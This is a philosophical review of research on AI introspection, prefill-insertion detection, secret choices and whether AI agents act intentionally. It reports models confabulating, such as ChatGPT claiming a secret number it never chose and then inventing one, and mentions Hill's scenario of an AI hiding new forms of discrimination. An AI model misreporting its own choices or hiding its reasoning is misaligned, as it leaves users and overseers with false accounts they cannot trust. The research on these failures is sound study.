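*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test for injected thoughts with 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen detected an injection in 54 percent of its coherent answers but named the right concept in only 14 percent. About three-quarters of the 4,733 wrong concepts it named were "apple".

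Lederman and Mahowald think the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then guess. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people explain their behavior by picking a plausible cause. Both involve guessing, but a model that guesses "apple" is picking a noun that is easy to think of rather than a plausible explanation.

Part of the effect comes from a tendency to say yes. With one setting that worked well for detecting injected thoughts, Qwen also claimed 29 percent of the time to feel as though it had hands, and 16 percent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the layers that Lederman and Mahowald trust most, these rates stayed below the rate for injected thoughts, so the tendency to say yes doesn't explain the whole result. But they also found that the results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, and *Emergent introspection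 does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports not finding the ability in one of the same two models.

### Do newer models recognize words they did not write?

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models about trivial preferences, such as whether they would pick indie games or blockbusters. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way in seven different wordings. Then they wrote text in the model's name that favored the opposite option. This text was the start of the model's answer, part of its reasoning, or a whole earlier reply. They then asked the model whether someone else had inserted any of its text.

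Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35 percent of these insertions, depending on the type, and never disowned unaltered text. Stronger prompting raised its detection of inserted reasoning to 95 percent, but warning models about insertions in advance also produced more false alarms.

Models also often returned to their usual preference without saying that anything was wrong. Opus 4.5 did this 28 percent of the time when the researchers inserted a whole earlier reply. When they wrote the start of its answer, the opposite was more common. In 28 percent of those cases, it went along with the insertion but recognized it when asked. Recognizing an insertion and following it seem to depend on different cues. Rewriting the inserted text in another model's style made Claude models more likely to disown it but had little consistent effect on whether they followed it, which depended mainly on whether the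 text contradicted their usual preference.

Wu's participants who kept explaining their original choice had made it a moment earlier and remembered details that were no longer on the screen. A model that drifts back to indie games may look like them, but Opus 4.5 had made no earlier choice in the conversation, so its usual preference was enough to lead it back to those games.

Some cues the models relied on had nothing to do with intention. On coding tasks, GPT-5.2 was more likely to claim successful work as its own than failed work. Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successes. In one set of transcripts, the researchers' software had left hidden formatting tags in the text, and Opus 4.5 cited them as a clue. When researchers replaced a reply and simply asked the models to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replacement.

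So a model may recognize an inserted reply much as a person recognizes that a letter isn't in her handwriting. This takes some self-knowledge but no memory of what one meant to write. Wang and colleagues didn't examine the models' internal states, so they can't say how often a check against an earlier state played a part.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked inside an older open model, Llama 3.1 70B. As a language model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to process later tokens. The researchers asked the model to think of a food, write about it, and then say whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. Without any intervention, it correctly answered no. When they replaced its stored results for the question with results from a different request, to describe haggis, it wrongly said that someone had tampered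 with its answer.

The researchers could also stop the model from detecting an insertion. It detected one when they began its answer with "Haggis is", but not after they swapped in the results from the haggis request. Across five topics, the swap lowered the probability that the model would report an insertion from between 56 and 99 percent to 16 percent or less. The swap worked even after the model had finished its answer, which suggests that the model makes the comparison only when it needs to report on it.

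Asvin G. and Lindsey describe the stored results as the model's intent. But the results they swapped in also carried a user's request for haggis. If a request for haggis precedes an essay about another food, a reader has reason to suspect tampering without knowing what the writer intended. The earlier experiment has a milder form of this problem. Adding the concept of bread may have made the sentence about the painting seem related to bread, so that the word looked like a sensible answer. The model's ability to repeat the sentence doesn't rule this out.

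### A secret choice that was never made

In all these experiments, the model had some state or text to consult. Shkolnikov tested models that had no choice to remember. He showed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only that they were done. His software wrote that reply for them, so every run had the same text and left the model in the same state. When he later asked which option the model had chosen, its answers were spread across all ten.

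In a comparison condition, the instructions stated which option was the model's secret choice, and the model gave that option a probability of about 99.9 percent. When asked for the option's value instead of its number, both models were right in all 160 cases. Shkolnikov also let a model pick an option at random and added the result to the conversation. The model's later answers matched the pick about 99 percent of the time. These models can therefore keep track of a secret choice, but they had none in the first condition.

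Once a choice appeared in the conversation, the models also gave reasons for it, whether or not any reason had led to it. When Shkolnikov supplied a reason along with the choice, for example that the option had an even number, they repeated it. Other researchers had asked models about secret choices at several points in a game and concluded that the models' beliefs were drifting. Shkolnikov found similar drift when no choice existed and almost none when one did.

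A model can still lean toward an answer before anyone asks. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, asked 43 model versions for a random number from 1 to 10, and 38 gave 7 most often. But this leaning is the same in every game and existed before the instruction to choose. A person may also have a favorite number and pick a different one on a given day. If the leaning made the model always answer 7, it would be harder to deny that the answer was settled in advance, but the instruction to choose would still not have settled it.

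*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model hosting Hangman with access only to the visible conversation can't choose a new secret word each game and reliably answer consistently with it. Suppose the letters revealed so far fit both "cat" and "car", and the player guesses T. The correct answer is yes if the model chose "cat" and no if it chose "car". But the model's state is the same in both cases, so its reply can't depend on which word it supposedly chose. Random sampling doesn't help, because the odds of each reply are also the same. The model could stay consistent by using the same word in every game, but then it would not be choosing a new secret each time.

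The problem comes from the setup of many chat systems, which discard a model's private reasoning after each turn. When Baldelli and colleagues let models keep that reasoning, or gave them a private notepad, the models could remember a secret word and answer consistently. Without either, a model may still claim to have a secret. In each of five games described in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026), ChatGPT claimed to have picked a number. When the user asked for it, ChatGPT made up a number in four of the games and said it had forgotten in the other.

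### Has anyone found the same absence in people?

None of the experiments on people shows an absence of this kind. Participants in choice blindness studies pointed to a face or clicked on an answer before the swap, and the experimenters recorded that choice. The split-brain patient who explained why he chose the shovel could not name the snowstorm, but his right hemisphere had seen it. These people explained their actions wrongly, but something had already determined what they did.

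The nearest human parallel is an opinion that someone forms only when asked for it. Wu draws on a tradition in psychology that says people often construct preferences on the spot instead of recalling them. A person asked to compare two brands of detergent may have had no view a minute earlier. If she then says she has always preferred one of them, she is describing an earlier state that never existed, as ChatGPT did with its number. Bem and McConnell's students made a similar mistake when they reported their new opinion as the one they had held a week before, though they had held a different opinion then, not none at all.

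A person can also say "done" without having picked a number, out of laziness or to tease. But she could have picked one, and if she had, she could usually name it later. A model that can store nothing outside the visible conversation cannot keep a hidden number to name later. Citing human lapses to defend parity therefore compares an occasional failure with one that the setup guarantees.

This gives a critic a good reason to reject a model's claim to have silently decided something when it had nowhere to store the decision, but it doesn't apply to everything a model does. When an AI agent deletes a file, the command enters the conversation, and the model has already computed the scores that made that command probable. The game with the secret number doesn't show whether those scores reflect anything that deserves to be called a reason.

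## Does human action meet a condition that AI behavior does not?

Unlike people, some chat systems cannot keep a secret number, but this is a difference in memory, and most actions don't depend on keeping a secret. Critics of the parity argument can point to other differences that may matter more: people act in line with the reasons they give, they have an inner life, their goals last, and nobody else directs them. For each difference, we need to ask whether it holds between people and language models, and whether it bears on action itself or on something further, such as responsibility or consciousness.

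### Living up to the reasons one gives

Zerilli and colleagues argued that human decisions are no more transparent than those of AI, since people often invent their reasons afterwards. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, replies that this overlooks what people do after giving a reason. He draws on philosophers, including Victoria McGeer, who think that people who state a belief or a reason are often committing themselves as well as describing their minds. For example, someone who says she believes the shop is closed gives others grounds to complain if she then sets off to shop there. Partly to avoid such complaints, people regulate themselves by bringing their later thought and action into line with the reasons they have stated.

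Peters gives the example of a recruiter who rejects an applicant and says that the applicant lacked relevant work experience. Suppose something else led her to reject the applicant. Her colleagues will now expect her to treat a lack of experience as grounds for rejection, and they will criticize her if she hires somebody with even less. If she meets their expectation, experience starts to influence whom she hires. Her explanation of the first rejection is still false, but it has become a good guide to her later decisions.

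Choice blindness research offers some support. In a 2018 experiment that Peters cites, Strandberg and colleagues reversed people's answers to political questions. The resulting change in attitude persisted a week later, especially among people who had given reasons for the false answer. The evidence from photographs of faces is mixed. In one follow-up that Peters cites, people went on choosing the face they had defended, but in the experiment by Vogel and colleagues, ordinary swaps had no significant effect on later choices. Arguing for a political opinion may commit people more than commenting on a stranger's face does.

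Peters also argues that people must usually know why they act. If they didn't, they would often fail to live up to their stated reasons, and others seldom accuse them of that. This argument is less convincing because such failures are hard to notice. The recruiter's colleagues would have to compare many of her decisions, and a reason such as "not the right experience" is vague enough to fit most of them.

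The AI systems Peters has in mind consist of two programs. The first makes decisions that are hard to follow, and the second tries to explain them, for instance by changing one input at a time and measuring how the output changes. Suppose the first program relies on ethnicity to predict which prisoners will reoffend after release. If ethnicity and age are correlated in the records, the second program may report that the prediction was based on age. This report can't make the first program start using age, so the report stays wrong until a programmer corrects it. A human official who gave the same false reason could start basing decisions on age.

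### Do language models keep to what they have written?

Language models don't have this division. The same network generates the explanation and the next decision, and its input for that decision includes the explanation. A false explanation could therefore influence what the model does later, as the recruiter's did.

Kumaran and colleagues showed that models favor answers presented as their own. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, which of two latitudes was right for a given city. Then they told it the answer and accuracy of an invented model and let Gemma answer again. Gemma changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when its original answer was visible and 32.5 percent of the time when the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx". When the invented model disagreed, the rates were 39.2 and 85.0 percent. Showing the original answer made no significant difference when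 the researchers attributed it to a different model.

In an easier task, the researchers asked Gemma which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent when it was shown its own answer, so it was not simply copying what it was shown. A sensible person also gives up a commitment that turns out to rest on an obvious mistake.

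These results don't show self-regulation by stated reasons, because Gemma gave an answer without a reason and then faced the same question again, whereas the recruiter has to apply her reason to new applicants. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer. The researchers put a "Yes" or "No" in a model's earlier turn, asked it a different question without telling it to be consistent, and measured how far the earlier answer shifted the odds of the next one. Within each model, the earlier answer left much the same pattern in the activations whatever the topic, and the effect of this pattern on the next answer depended on the model's size and training. A recruiter who has cited a lack of experience should become stricter about experience but not about everything, so the models' behavior looks more like a general pull from having said yes or no than commitment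 to a reason.

In Bem and McConnell's experiment, students moved toward the view they had defended in an essay if they believed they were free to refuse. *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) reports a similar experiment in which researchers had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, then urged it to ignore the essay and give its "true attitude". Its attitude shifted toward the essay, and it shifted further when the researchers had told the model that it could freely choose which side to take. They had predicted that offering a machine a choice would make no difference. The result fits self-regulation, but it also fits a model that has learned from human writing how people talk after they have chosen a side, though people presumably learn consistency partly from each other as well.

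Developers can also train for consistency directly, as *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes. Suppose someone asks a model how it handles requests involving discrimination, and it answers that it refuses them. The answer is consistent with the model's behavior only if the model refuses an actual request of that kind in a separate conversation, and the training rewards this consistency. A critic could object that the developers are regulating the model, rather than the model regulating itself. But on Peters's own account, people learn to match their actions to their words as they grow up, and other people's criticism keeps them doing so.

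None of these studies tested whether an agent that gives a false reason for an action will later act on that reason. Researchers could let the agent that tidies the shared folder explain a deletion by saying the file was a duplicate, then bring back the storage warning and see whether it deletes a file that has no copy. In some runs they would remove the explanation from the conversation, and in others attribute it to a different agent. If the agent spared the new file only when it saw the explanation as its own, it would be doing what Peters thinks sets people apart.

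Humans and models would still differ in how long a change of opinion lasts. Strandberg's participants kept their new opinions for a week, but a model that starts a new conversation usually has no access to the old one unless someone has given it lasting notes. Models may also give way too easily. Kumaran and colleagues calculated that, when Gemma's own answer was hidden from it, contrary advice lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have.

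But action does not seem to require self-regulation. The clerk deleted her file before anyone asked her why, so nothing she did later to live up to her answer could have made the deletion intentional. Dogs and babies never state reasons, but they fetch balls and grab spoons on purpose. Peters doesn't claim that action requires self-regulation, since his subject is how far we can trust explanations. Self-regulation and the commitment that Keshet demands matter more to responsibility than to action. An agent that nobody can hold to its word is hard to rely on and perhaps pointless to blame, even if it acts.

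### Inner experience and the meaning of "intention"

In *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense* (2026), the computer scientist Jessica Hullman objects to a common version of the parity argument. People who describe AI systems as reasoning or intending often defend these words by pointing out that humans misreport their own reasoning and intentions. Hullman calls this bad logic. A person's report and a model's report may both be inaccurate, but we have no solid reason to think that similar processes produced them.

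*LLMorphism* (2026) warns of the related mistake of concluding from chatbots' fluent text that human minds work like language models. One form of this mistake is the belief that introspection is just a story people make up afterwards. The warning is relevant to anyone who cites research on confabulation, because that research leaves many of our explanations of ourselves unrefuted.

Hullman is right that similar errors are poor evidence of similar processes. Two clocks may both be an hour slow, one because its battery is dying and the other because nobody changed it in spring. But the numbered version of the parity argument doesn't depend on the processes being similar, so her objection applies only to the further claim that models must have intentions because they make the same mistakes about intentions as people do.

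Hullman also thinks we believe in reasoning, desire and intention in the first place because we notice certain differences in ourselves, such as between thinking something through and going through the motions, or between wanting a job and having drifted into it. Using these words for other people causes no trouble, since we assume they have an inner life like ours. But in her view, when we apply the words to machines, we keep the part of their meaning that shows in behavior and leave out the part that made us believe in these things. In a comment below the post, she adds that she isn't asking people to stop using the words for machines where they help.

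One can reply that how we learned a word doesn't determine what it applies to. People first learned about heat by touching things, but the word "hot" also applies to a furnace too hot to touch. We may have learned what intending is partly from how it feels, and still use the word for any state that plays the same part in producing behavior. Wegner's experiment with the shared cursor also suggests that the feeling is an unreliable guide to what we intended.

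One objection to this reply is that physicists could describe heat without mentioning how it feels once they had found out what heat is, but nobody has done the same for intention. Some philosophers hold that only a conscious being can have thoughts about anything. If they are right, a system without experience has no intentions and cannot act. The causal theory itself doesn't require consciousness, because it defines action by what an attitude causes and by what route, whatever having the attitude is like. Hullman's difference is therefore a difference in consciousness, and it matters to whether something can act only for those who believe that intentions require consciousness.

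### Do the goals of language models last?

The causal theory requires that an agent have beliefs and desires to act on. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models have any. They find strong evidence that models represent the world. In one experiment, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and could then read the state of the board from its activations with an error rate of 1.7 percent. But Goldstein and Levinstein think it is an open question whether models also have robust dispositions to act.

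On one influential view, wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. For example, Larry wants a cream soda if he tends to go wherever he thinks he can get one. If he went to Gus's when a friend phrased a question one way but to the dentist's when the friend changed a word, we would doubt that he wanted a soda. Language models can behave very differently after small changes to a prompt, and Goldstein and Levinstein regard this as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

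They suggest two ways to answer it. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent, so that one instance of a model wants to beat you at chess while another, writing a poem, has no interest in chess. Or perhaps the model has a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people to achieve it. Its inconsistency would then be a sign of lying and wouldn't show that it has no beliefs.

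The idea that models just want to please may explain too much, because almost any answer could be an attempt to please somebody. It also fits poorly with Kumaran and colleagues' findings. They would expect such a model to overreact to both agreement and disagreement, but Gemma overreacted almost entirely to disagreement, and it gave way less when it was confident.

Treating each conversation as a separate agent works better here. An agent needs a goal when it acts, but the goal needn't last for years. A man with severe amnesia, who forgets every conversation within minutes, can still make a cup of tea on purpose. Goldstein and Levinstein count the lack of lasting memory against AI agents because we expect a believer's beliefs to build up over time. For the question of action, the lack of memory may show only that the agent is short-lived.

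There is better evidence of lasting goals within a single task. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that break a large job into parts, write the code, test it, and try something else when a plan fails. Like the traveler's preparations for her flight, these steps all serve one end. Some wavering is compatible with having a lasting goal. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* reports that, in small grid worlds, a model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. A person choosing a route on a map may waver as much, but we don't conclude that she has no destination in mind.

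Users also set the goals of most AI agents, which Goldstein and Levinstein think makes it harder to say that the agents have desires of their own. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that people and animals can form and revise their ultimate goals, whereas current AI agents mostly choose only the steps toward a goal someone gives them. They treat agency as a collection of capacities that come in degrees, including planning, learning from results and working without outside control. Even a sponge larva, which swims toward light and finds a place to settle on a reef, has a little agency. On this view, a goal from outside reduces an agent's autonomy but doesn't prevent it from acting. The clerk, for example, tidied the folder on purpose even though her employer told her to do it.

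A harder worry, which Goldstein and Levinstein take from Raphaël Millière, is that training gives models only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. Pretraining, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's request all influence a model's behavior, with no clear order of priority. If an agent's apparent goal were just the result of these competing influences, there might be no desire behind its behavior. People are inconsistent too, and the order of names on a ballot can sway some of them. How inconsistent an agent can be before we should stop attributing desires to it is a question of degree, and researchers can investigate it by rewording prompts and checking whether a plan stays the same. Unlike the differences in self-regulation and inner experience, the difference in stability bears directly on action, because an agent can't act on a desire it doesn't have.

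### When another agent steers the process

Another person can divert the causal chain between a reason and a result. In 1979, Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads a man's intentions from his brain and decides to produce exactly the nerve impulses needed to carry them out. The man intends to raise his arm and it goes up, but only because the neurophysiologist chose to make that happen. The philosopher John Bishop called this "heteromesial" deviance, in which the chain from an intention to a matching movement runs through a second agent's intentional action. Philosophers widely agree that the man did not raise his arm intentionally.

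In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff (2025) applies this idea to an argument about free will by Derk Pereboom. Pereboom describes four versions of Professor Plum, who decides for selfish reasons to murder Ms. White. The right-hand column of the table extends the comparison to language models, which neither philosopher discusses.

| Case | What leads to Plum's decision | Nearest counterpart in a language model |
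|---|---|---|
| 1 | Just before he deliberates, neuroscientists press a button that makes him reason more selfishly. | Researchers alter the model's activations while it is choosing. |
| 2 | The neuroscientists who created him programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time. | Developers train the model to favor certain kinds of answer. |
| 3 | His home and community trained him rigorously to reason that way. | The same training, if we think of it as schooling. |
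| 4 | He is an ordinary person in a world where earlier causes determine everything. | None, since somebody has trained every model. |

Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in case 1 and that no step from one case to the next makes a relevant difference, so Plum isn't responsible in case 4 either. Buckareff replies that case 1 is different because Plum doesn't even make the decision intentionally. He thinks agents must guide the process themselves, responding to their own reasons until they have carried out their intention. In case 1, the neuroscientists guide Plum's deliberation to the result they want. A device they had programmed to intervene in their absence would undermine Plum's agency just as much, because it would be carrying out their intentions.

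Outside help doesn't always have this effect. If part of Plum's brain were damaged and a reliable implant took over its function, he would still make his own decisions, because the implant would have no aims of its own and would function as part of him. News doesn't have this effect either. Someone who behaves more selfishly after learning that his team has lost is responding to his surroundings, and nobody arranged the loss to make him choose a particular thing.

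Buckareff's verdict on case 1 is open to dispute. Peacocke's neurophysiologist intervenes between an intention and a movement, but Pereboom's neuroscientists only make selfish considerations weigh more heavily with Plum, who then deliberates. Pereboom stipulates that Plum still responds to reasons as genuine agents do. Even if Plum didn't make the decision himself, he may still have killed Ms. White on purpose. The neuroscientists' button, like Frank's hidden bias, may have distorted only how Plum came to have his reason.

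For language models, the closest parallel to the button is Lindsey's experiment, in which he added the concept of bread to a model's activations. If a researcher steered an agent's activations in this way to ensure that it deleted a file, Buckareff would presumably say that the researcher was the one who acted. No one would count words that a programmer typed at the start of a model's reply as the model's action. But most AI behavior involves neither kind of interference.

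Training gives the model general tendencies before it acts. The developers don't know about the shared folder, let alone intend the agent to delete a particular file. Buckareff treats programming and upbringing as quite different from direct manipulation. He suggests that if programming or upbringing takes anything away from Plum, it appears to be his freedom and not his ability to act intentionally. A trained model could therefore act even if its training were more like programming than upbringing.

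Training an AI model resembles raising a child in that it works through examples and correction, and nobody knows in advance what the learner will do in every new situation. But developers have far more control than parents do. They can start again if they dislike the result, and the model has no earlier values with which to resist. Peters adds that a doctor's unexplained hunch may rest on rules she once learned and thought through, whereas machine learning systems largely find their own correlations. He admits that people absorb prejudices in the same way as rules. The contrast is also weaker for language models, which learn from textbooks as well as other human writing. These differences affect who is responsible. If a company had trained an agent to delete embarrassing files, we would blame the company, whether or not the deletion counted as the agent's action.

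A model usually responds to a prompt as a clerk responds to a request, and it can refuse or ask a question. The user wants a particular result, as does anyone who asks a favor. Prompting would be closer to manipulation if a nonsense string made the agent delete files regardless of their contents, because the string would then work like the neuroscientists' button.

Unlike the device in Buckareff's example, the agent tidying the folder isn't taking over somebody else's deliberation. This counts against the objection that the agent is only a device for carrying out its user's intentions, so that only the user acts. Buckareff also considers who receives the feedback. He thinks the process in case 1 responds to the neuroscientists, not to Plum. But if the AI agent finds a note that a customer's case is open and keeps the file while its user is asleep, the agent makes the adjustment, not the user.

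### List's single test

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes testing people and machines alike by whether we have good explanatory reasons to treat them as agents that have beliefs and goals, choose among alternatives and control what they do. List calls this combination free will, by which he means the modest kind of choice and control that a judge looks for when distinguishing a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker. An agent has control if its mental states make the difference to its actions. For example, when List raises his arm to vote yes in a committee, his intention makes the difference if his arm would have stayed down without it and would still have gone up with it in similar circumstances.

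List argues that whether an AI system has alternatives depends on how we describe it, in reply to the objection that its algorithm fixes what it does next. The exact state of a computer's circuits may leave only one possible next step, but a description of the system's beliefs and goals can leave several options open. We explain people's actions in the same way. A political scientist who wants to know why someone voted for a party considers the voter's options and preferences, even if the state of the voter's brain left only one possible outcome.

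List credits something with choice only if treating it as an agent explains more than the alternatives do. A thermostat fails this test because treating it as a switch explains its behavior at least as well as saying that it wants the room to be warmer. List says the same of a simple chess program that picks whichever move scores highest by a fixed rule. He thinks an AI system could pass if it were so complex that no other kind of explanation was practical.

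The test does not require consciousness, moral responsibility or unprompted action, all of which critics raise. List holds that something could choose and control its behavior without experiencing anything. He also thinks that moral responsibility requires the ability to think about right and wrong, which animals arguably lack even though they make choices. An agent that acts only when prompted can also pass, and List compares it to a hibernating animal whose agency is temporarily dormant. But he accepts that if a model gives inconsistent answers to different prompts, this is a reason to doubt that it has beliefs and desires.

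An explanation that is impractical now may become easy later, and it would be odd if an agent no longer counted as having acted because engineers had found a simpler way to describe it. List can avoid this result because he allows that a successful explanation may be only evidence of agency, as a driving license is evidence that someone can drive. Such evidence can be misleading, since someone can forget how to drive and still have a license.

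List's account of control also leaves the problem of deviance unsolved. Suppose a climber is so nervous that his grip fails whenever he forms the intention to let go. He would have held on without the intention, and would also have lost his grip in similar circumstances if he had the intention. His intention makes the difference in List's sense, but he doesn't let go on purpose. List's test is therefore better at identifying things that can act than at showing which of their movements are actions.

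## Can machines fairly be held to a stricter standard than people?

People who object to a double standard may mean the standard for deciding whether a machine acts at all, or the standard it should meet before we rely on it. Something can meet one without meeting the other. A bank relies on a time lock to keep its vault shut overnight, although the lock doesn't act. A cashier who steals from the till does act, but the bank won't leave her alone with the money again.

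A stricter standard for machines than for people concerns when we should rely on them, so it implies nothing about whether they act intentionally. Hospitals require far more training of surgeons than of porters, and nobody infers that porters don't do things on purpose. The stakes also affect how far we should rely on someone, but not whether he acts intentionally. A manager may let a new employee order stationery long before she lets him sign contracts, but he orders the stationery just as intentionally.

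Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *Relative explainability and double standards in medical decision-making*, point out that holding medical AI to a higher standard than doctors may be justified. It is a double standard only if no relevant difference supports it. Philosophers have proposed several such differences.

### Hill on two ways of being opaque

Zerilli and colleagues argued that if we accept officials whose thinking is hidden, we have little ground for demanding more transparency from machines. Hill is willing to grant that AI can be as transparent as people, but he thinks their hidden processes differ. Those behind human decisions evolved slowly, in similar environments, and are much the same from one person to the next, whereas those of AI systems change quickly and come from very different data and goals.

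His most extreme example is a system that turns the universe into paper clips as a strange way of fulfilling its instructions. No human official would do that, whatever she was thinking. If the system could also give plausible reasons for each step, as people do, the danger would only be harder to spot. Hill makes the same point about discrimination. Prejudiced officials discriminate in predictable ways, whereas AI may invent new ways to discriminate and to hide it.

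Hill's argument requires only that hidden processes in people be safer than those in machines. Predictable forms of prejudice have done enormous harm, but a familiar danger is easier to guard against. His claim about uniformity is weaker. Two copies of the same language model have identical parameters, while no two clerks' brains are nearly that alike. We can therefore learn a good deal about every copy by testing one, although any flaw will also affect every office that uses the model. When the developer releases a new version, the old one's record becomes a poorer guide.

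Hill accepts that there might be no reason to treat opaque AI differently from people if there were only one kind, it changed slowly, and we had watched it for a long time. He would also refuse to entrust decisions to new kinds of humans who were as varied and unpredictable as AI. This makes his standard consistent, but it weakens the case for requiring transparency specifically. A manager who has watched an agent handle ten thousand files may have the assurance Hill wants without being able to explain any of its deletions. Hill can answer that a long record covers only situations that have come up, and that the paper clip worry concerns one that hasn't.

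### Günther and Kasirzadeh on design

Günther and Kasirzadeh say they are defending a "double standard", but they give reasons for it, so in the terms used here it is a higher standard. Their two arguments cover different situations.

One argument for a stricter standard is known as the argument from determination. Zerilli and colleagues want people to explain machine decisions as they explain human ones, by beliefs and goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. We can also explain a machine's behavior by its design. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, crashed and killed 189 people after a sensor sent a false reading to the software that adjusted the plane's angle. The software relied heavily on that one sensor, and it pushed the nose down. We could say that the software "believed"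 the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct this. But to prevent another crash, engineers need to know that a false reading from one sensor could make the software push the nose down.

Günther and Kasirzadeh add that engineers can usually inspect and change an algorithm's design more easily than anyone can inspect or change a brain. People also choose that design, so they bear more responsibility for what an algorithm does than for what another adult decides. Both sides agree that important decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably feasible. If machines can be made more transparent than people, we should by default require more transparency from them, at least in matters such as loans, criminal sentences and automated transport.

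They note that design can help explain human behavior too. When a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily, we explain the swearing by the disorder, not by a wish to offend. They think the difference is that we can seldom explain human behavior this way. But their example also shows that needing a design explanation tells us little about whether an action was intentional. The disorder explains the swearing and shows that it was unintentional, whereas the faulty sensor doesn't show that the software acted unintentionally. A pilot who pushed the nose down because he trusted a broken instrument would have made a mistake, but he would still have pushed it down on purpose.

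One can reply that knowing how a system is built may not explain what it does. A developer can read every parameter of a language model and still be unable to say why it deleted a particular file. But access to the parameters lets the developer run experiments, such as repeating the task with one thing changed. Günther and Kasirzadeh also allow exceptions to their default, for example where a strict rule would keep a powerful but opaque system from making a breakthrough. The case for the default is strongest when someone withholds transparency they could easily provide. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) describes how owners of decision-making systems keep them opaque on purpose, citing trade secrets or the fear that applicants would game them.

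Their other argument concerns "proper black boxes", systems whose reasons, if they have any, nobody can put into words. They imagine a network that detects dogs in pictures from 1,200 numbers, each representing the color of a pixel. One of the factors that decides its answer might be:

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

This may work very well, but it doesn't correspond to any belief we could state, such as that dogs have four legs. Researchers might find that the answer would have changed if the second pixel had been blue, but in the next picture that pixel may make no difference. A second program could offer an approximate explanation in ordinary words, but nobody could check whether that explanation is accurate, because nobody can interpret the original factor. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we have to ask for design explanations of such systems because no other kind is available.

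This argument applies to fewer systems than one might expect. They accept that we can predict some programs, including some chess computers, very well by attributing beliefs and intentions to them, and that Zerilli and colleagues are right about those programs. An AI agent may resemble the dog detector internally and the chess computer in its behavior. If it regularly spares files after reading that a customer's case is open, the manager can predict what it will do from what it has read and what she has asked it to do. She doesn't have to find the belief among its activations, just as she has never looked in the clerk's brain for beliefs.

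Near the end of their paper, Günther and Kasirzadeh write that we are "in no position to consider" truly opaque algorithms as rational agents or decision makers. Their argument about transparency doesn't support this claim about agency. On Dennett's view, a system that *nobody* could ever predict by attributing beliefs to it would have no beliefs. But our inability to find out a system's reasons doesn't show that it has none. The clerk, for example, has a real motive even though the manager can't find out what it is.

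### Courts, colleagues and certificates

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure thinks it is a mistake to compare a single human mind with a single network, because so much human reasoning happens in institutions. A judge's thinking may be opaque, but she has to give reasons in public, and a higher court can overturn her on appeal. Professional bodies and colleagues check doctors in similar ways. Maclure would legally require organizations to be able to explain and justify automated decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. The requirement rests on John Rawls's idea of public reason, according to which those who hold power over others owe them reasons that people with different outlooks could accept.

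Other writers give examples of such checks. Clients often follow a solicitor's advice without hearing all the reasons for it, but, as *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* observes, the solicitor must be ready to justify it if required. Psychiatrists who testify in court have biases and disagree with each other about the same evidence, but *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* notes that they face cross-examination and are personally accountable for their opinions. Adams (2023), in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, adds that when a doctor can't explain her own decision, someone who studies the habits and norms of her profession may find the reason there.

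These checks reveal less than they seem to about what moved the decider. A judge who settled on the outcome first and looked for precedents later can still publish excellent reasons. Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, defend the law's tolerance of this. In their view, the test in administrative law is whether an institution's reasons justify a decision, and an official's private motives are irrelevant. If so, a court could review a ruling drafted by a machine in the same way. They suggest that one of the main reasons we require decisions to be reviewable is that people are good at inventing explanations.

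Institutions can also test machines before anyone relies on them. Kempt and colleagues propose certifying medical AI much as regulators certify drugs, by how well it works and what harm it does. If an oracle never gave a wrong diagnosis, they argue, we would be curious about how it worked but would have no practical need to know. But a doctor can take responsibility for her mistakes and an AI system can't, which they see as one reason to ask more of AI than of a doctor's rules of thumb. A hospital or a developer could take responsibility instead, though somebody has to settle in advance which one.

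Holm (2023) uses the name "Validation View" for the idea that testing is enough. He defends the rival "Explanation View", on which clinicians must have access to an explanation of why the system produced its output. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of 34 publications, found no consensus on this dispute and no trend toward one.

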